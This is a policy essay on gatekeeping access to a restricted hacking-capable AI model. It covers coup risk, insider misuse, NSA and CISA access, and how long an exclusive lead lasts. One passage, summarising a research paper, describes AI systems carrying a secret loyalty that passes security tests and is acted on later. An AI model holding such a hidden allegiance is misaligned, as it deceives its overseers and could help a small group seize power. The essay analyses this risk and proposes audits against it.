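### Why a coup needs people

In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

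*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems could do most of that work, a leader who controlled the systems would need far fewer people to agree. A small group, or even one person, could then take power in an established democracy. The paper identifies three things that raise the risk:

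- Open loyalty: AI systems that obey one leader replace people in the army and the civil service.
- Secret loyalty: someone builds a hidden allegiance into systems that pass their security tests and act on it later.
- Exclusive access: a few people in a company or government have abilities that nobody else has, in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking.

Vetting mainly affects exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues expect exclusive access to become a bigger problem if AI starts to automate AI research, because the leading project could then pull far ahead before others caught up.

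The argument concerns AI that outperforms people across most of these fields. Mythos can find software flaws but can't command a brigade, so a restricted 2026 model could at most contribute to a coup. The more realistic worry is that access arrangements made for today's models will still be in place when much stronger models arrive.

The paper recommends that companies enforce rules against misuse that also bind their own leaders, have auditors look for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. It advises against merging development into a single national project unless other risks make that necessary.

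Gatekeepers can share a model with several independent groups without releasing it to everyone, so they can still vet who gets it. But they also have to consider how independent the recipients are as a group. Two hundred organisations that all depend on defence contracts would be a weaker check on the Pentagon than ten that don't, such as a court system, a newspaper group and the investigators who work for Congress. Anthropic judges applicants one at a time, which tells it whether each is trustworthy but not whether the members as a whole could resist a government or Anthropic itself.

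### Who could keep the model for themselves

A developer has each model before anyone else does, and customer vetting doesn't cover its own staff. A chief executive could use a model to break into a regulator's email without having to apply for access. The obvious remedy is to treat internal use like a customer's, by logging it, requiring a second person to approve any work done without the model's safeguards, and letting an outside auditor read the logs.

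Competition between developers also offers protection. As long as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have similar models, a company that misused its own model would face defenders equipped by the other two. This protection is weakest just after one company makes a big advance, which is also when that company is most likely to restrict access to the new model.

A government is a more dangerous gatekeeper than a company because it already has police, soldiers and prisons. If it sees every model first and also chooses the other users, it can give itself a head start and deny its critics access. A company has no army, so a private gatekeeper that can refuse the government is a useful check. For example, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a classified contract to let the NSA keep using Anthropic's products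 was being finalised. According to the report, the contract left out the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and barred use of the model on Americans' data. Officials said the White House wanted other companies to accept similar contracts.

That check is fragile because it depends on one company's willingness to lose business, and a government with several suppliers can switch to one that will agree. Buying from several suppliers protects the state from a single company with a hidden agenda, as Davidson and colleagues intend, but it also makes each company's refusal matter less. Only a law that binds the agencies themselves avoids this problem.

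A credentialing body doesn't have the model, so it can't keep the capability for itself, but it could help someone else monopolise it. If every developer relied on the same register, a president who wanted to weaken an opposition-run state before an election could pressure one small organisation to suspend the credentials of that state's security staff. Without a shared register, he would have to persuade each developer separately, and any of them might refuse or tell the press. Having several issuing bodies, and requiring a judge's approval to suspend a public authority's credentials, would make this much harder.

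### What US agencies obtained in 2026

The NSA was reportedly one of about 40 additional organisations that got Mythos Preview at the start of Project Glasswing. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency tried the model first on its own systems and then on Microsoft's, and the Financial Times later reported that it had begun to explore offensive uses. By August, officials were describing experiments on the defences of US military networks and on networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, where the agency wanted to see how well Mythos could identify weaknesses.

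"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference that month, as reported in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He didn't say which companies were involved or whether the agency had received any unreleased model. "Access" could mean anything from an ordinary account to a copy running inside a government network. A national security directive from June had already required defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay and to avoid depending on one supplier.

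By contrast, CISA, the main civilian agency for cyber defence, wasn't on the list for Mythos Preview in April, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency got full access about a week before 17 June, roughly two months after the launch, and still had no clear guidance from the White House. By July, a CISA team was using Mythos to scan the federal government's code, according to Reuters' sources cited in *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026).

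Nobody has explained CISA's delay, which may have been due more to disorder than to policy. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the agency had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and had never replaced its chief AI officer. Whatever the reason, CISA, which helps water utilities, got the model two months after the agency that breaks into foreign networks.

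The June export directive then affected the government itself. Some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though the agency may have kept earlier versions. A US official also told The Economist's defence editor that NSA teams testing the security of internal networks had lost access because their permission came through Glasswing. One part of the government had disrupted another part's work, apparently without planning to, so the government wasn't acting as a single gatekeeper that summer. This makes a deliberate power grab seem slightly less likely, but it is less reassuring about the government's competence.

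On 30 November, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that American citizens operate for US government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) says this is the first Mythos model offered there, and that GovCloud is the first place where approved customers can use a Mythos model on data covered by US arms export rules. Public sector security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program, so Anthropic decides which of them can use the model to look for flaws in a benefits system or an emergency call service.

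This spreads the capability to more parts of the state, which should make it harder for one agency to monopolise. It also makes more public bodies depend on a private company's approval. Both effects are probably good for security in the short run, because a county that can't get the model is worse off than one that has to ask Anthropic for it.

### One director for attack and defence

The same general runs the NSA, is responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive networks, and commands US Cyber Command, which carries out military cyber operations. He had promised to balance these roles, and before his confirmation the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) asked him which he considered most important.

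Access decisions make that balance harder to strike. If the NSA knows of a flaw in a widely used router, it can tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for spying. A defender with Mythos may find the same flaw and get it fixed, which protects everyone who owns the router but also ends the spying. An agency that uses such flaws therefore has a reason to want some defenders to wait for access. There is no public evidence that the NSA has kept anyone out for this reason, but the list of trusted partners is secret, so outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

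The NSA has made this kind of choice before, with bad results. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning the company, which released a patch in March 2017. In April a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May attackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, and English hospitals that hadn't installed the patch cancelled thousands of appointments.

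The NSA's director also decides which models fall under the June executive order, which gives the government 30 days of early access. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. A capable model can find many software flaws in a month. A simple rule would reduce the conflict. An agency that uses a model to find a flaw during early access would have to tell the software's maker, unless officials from a civilian department agreed to a short delay. The United States already has an interagency process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, but intelligence agencies take part in it and most of its decisions stay secret.

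The order does involve other agencies. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the test and the voluntary framework together. The NSA has good reason to be involved, since few organisations know as much about how foreign spies attack networks. But it could advise on those attacks without having any say over which defenders get a model.

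The obvious civilian alternative, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was losing influence in the same months. Lawfare describes a contest between the intelligence agencies and Commerce over who should test advanced models, during which the centre took down a web page announcing its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In late June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test results. If those reports were right, defenders outside the government lost one of the few independent sources on what the models could do.

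### Patching instead of restricting

The Stimson Center argues that restricting access is the wrong priority, whether companies or governments do it. Gated releases and export controls leave the most powerful models with a few firms and agencies, whose judgement everyone else has to rely on. They also do not fix the weaknesses that make AI-assisted attacks dangerous. Finding flaws was already easier than fixing them, and Mythos reports them faster than many organisations can patch them. The think tank would put more money and political attention into faster patching, better detection of intruders and support for open models, which outsiders can inspect and adapt.

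Its strongest evidence is that the administration proposed cutting up to $707 million and as many as 766 jobs from CISA in the same year that Washington treated Mythos as a national security emergency. CISA's acting director later told staff that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people, so part of the cut may not last. Some experts also doubted that CISA had protected infrastructure well even before it shrank. Still, a hospital that can't install patches gets little benefit from a rule about who may use Mythos.

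The usual reply is that wide release would arm attackers before defenders were ready. When WannaCry struck, for example, hospitals were still vulnerable even though the patch had been available for two months. Defenders have to update every machine, because an attacker needs only one that is unpatched. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, criminals could have started exploiting flaws the same day defenders started looking for them. On 22 June the Five Eyes intelligence partners warned that advanced AI could change cyber threats within months rather than years.

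Elly Rostoum, writing for the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, describes OpenAI's attempt at a middle course, which the company calls "controlled acceleration". OpenAI assumes that criminals will adopt whatever tools exist, so it wants to equip vetted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. Rostoum expects the offensive capability to spread eventually, as earlier ones did, which would mean that vetting can only delay that spread.

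The Stimson Center partly accepts this. It allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. It mainly objects to making the restriction permanent and to setting a precedent that less scrupulous companies could use. Restriction and resilience compete mainly for political attention, since developers pay for their own vetting and Congress funds CISA.

### How long exclusive access lasts

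A restriction on a capability stops working once an open-weight model has the same capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about 4 months. The UK AI Security Institute puts the gap at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Nathan Lambert, a researcher cited by the Stimson Center, thinks it is 6 to 9 months, and Ee and Kraprayoon estimated about 8.

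Mythos Preview launched on 7 April, so each estimate implies a date by which an open-weight model should have matched it.

| Estimate | Lag | Expected match for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 4 months | Early August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | Early August to early November 2026 |
| Lambert | 6 to 9 months | Early October 2026 to early January 2027 |
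| Ee and Kraprayoon | About 8 months | Early December 2026 |

By the shortest estimate, the head start lasted four months. CISA spent two of those months waiting, and Anthropic opened its public application process for Mythos two months after the head start ended.

These are averages over past models, and the lag in hacking ability may be different. The most recent evidence is a remark by Brad Medairy, who runs the cybersecurity business at the consultancy Booz Allen. He said at the end of November that American models still had a clear advantage in finding vulnerabilities. Booz Allen isn't neutral, because it sells security work to the US government and took part in Anthropic's programme. Medairy was also comparing the newest models on each side, and the American ones would be ahead whether the lag was four months or twelve.

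Benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the leading closed models than they are, because developers can tune a model for a well-known test. But for a criminal, the lag can be shorter than it looks, because a slightly weaker model that never refuses may be more useful than a stronger one that usually does.

### What a few months are worth

The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose attackers do damage in proportion to the number of dangerous flaws still open, and defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every h months. A restriction that keeps the capability from attackers for L months then prevents a share of the total damage equal to 1 − 2^(−L/h). A four-month restriction prevents about 21% of the damage if defenders need a year to fix half the flaws, and 50% if they need four months.

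The same invented figures allow a rough comparison of the two policies, starting from slow patching and no restriction:

- A four-month restriction alone prevents about 21% of the damage.
- Faster patching alone, with half the flaws fixed in four months instead of twelve, prevents about 67%.
- Both together prevent about 83%.

This calculation supports the Stimson Center's view about where extra effort would do the most good, though tripling the speed of patching might be far harder than running a vetting programme. It doesn't support dropping the restriction, because even with fast patching, attackers who had to wait four months would do half as much damage as attackers who didn't. The calculation leaves out new flaws and assumes that vetting keeps every attacker out until the open-weight models arrive.

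Biology looks worse, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer than four months. With such a short lag, vetting would achieve much less unless governments used the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile medical supplies.

A short lag also makes concentration less dangerous. If a ministry planned to dominate its opponents through better hacking, those opponents could download a similar model a few months later and use it to secure their own systems. This is the main reason not to panic about Glasswing's small membership. A longer lag would make vetting more useful but also make a monopoly more dangerous, so anyone who wants restrictions to last for years also needs stronger controls on the people who hold the models.

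Even a four-month lead could matter. Someone who breaks into a network during those months can leave a hidden way back in, or copy files that stay useful for decades. The published lags also generally start at a model's release, so they exclude any earlier period when a developer or an intelligence agency used it privately. A government can also run thousands of copies of an open-weight model, while an activist who downloads it may be able to run only one.

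Whoever gets each new model first also stays about four months ahead, and how much that helps depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every four months, the leader's model can complete tasks twice as long. If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same lead would mean tasks 16 times as long (2⁴). Davidson and colleagues fear this situation most, and a four-month lag wouldn't prevent it, however reassuring that lag looks in 2026.

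Gatekeepers could limit the danger by giving each restriction an end date. A developer might announce that it will open a capability to all verified defenders after four months, and to the public once open-weight models have caught up, unless it publishes a reason for waiting longer. The same rule could apply to an intelligence agency's exclusive access, except that the agency would give its reasons to a congressional committee in private. Attackers would also learn the date, but they can already read estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up.
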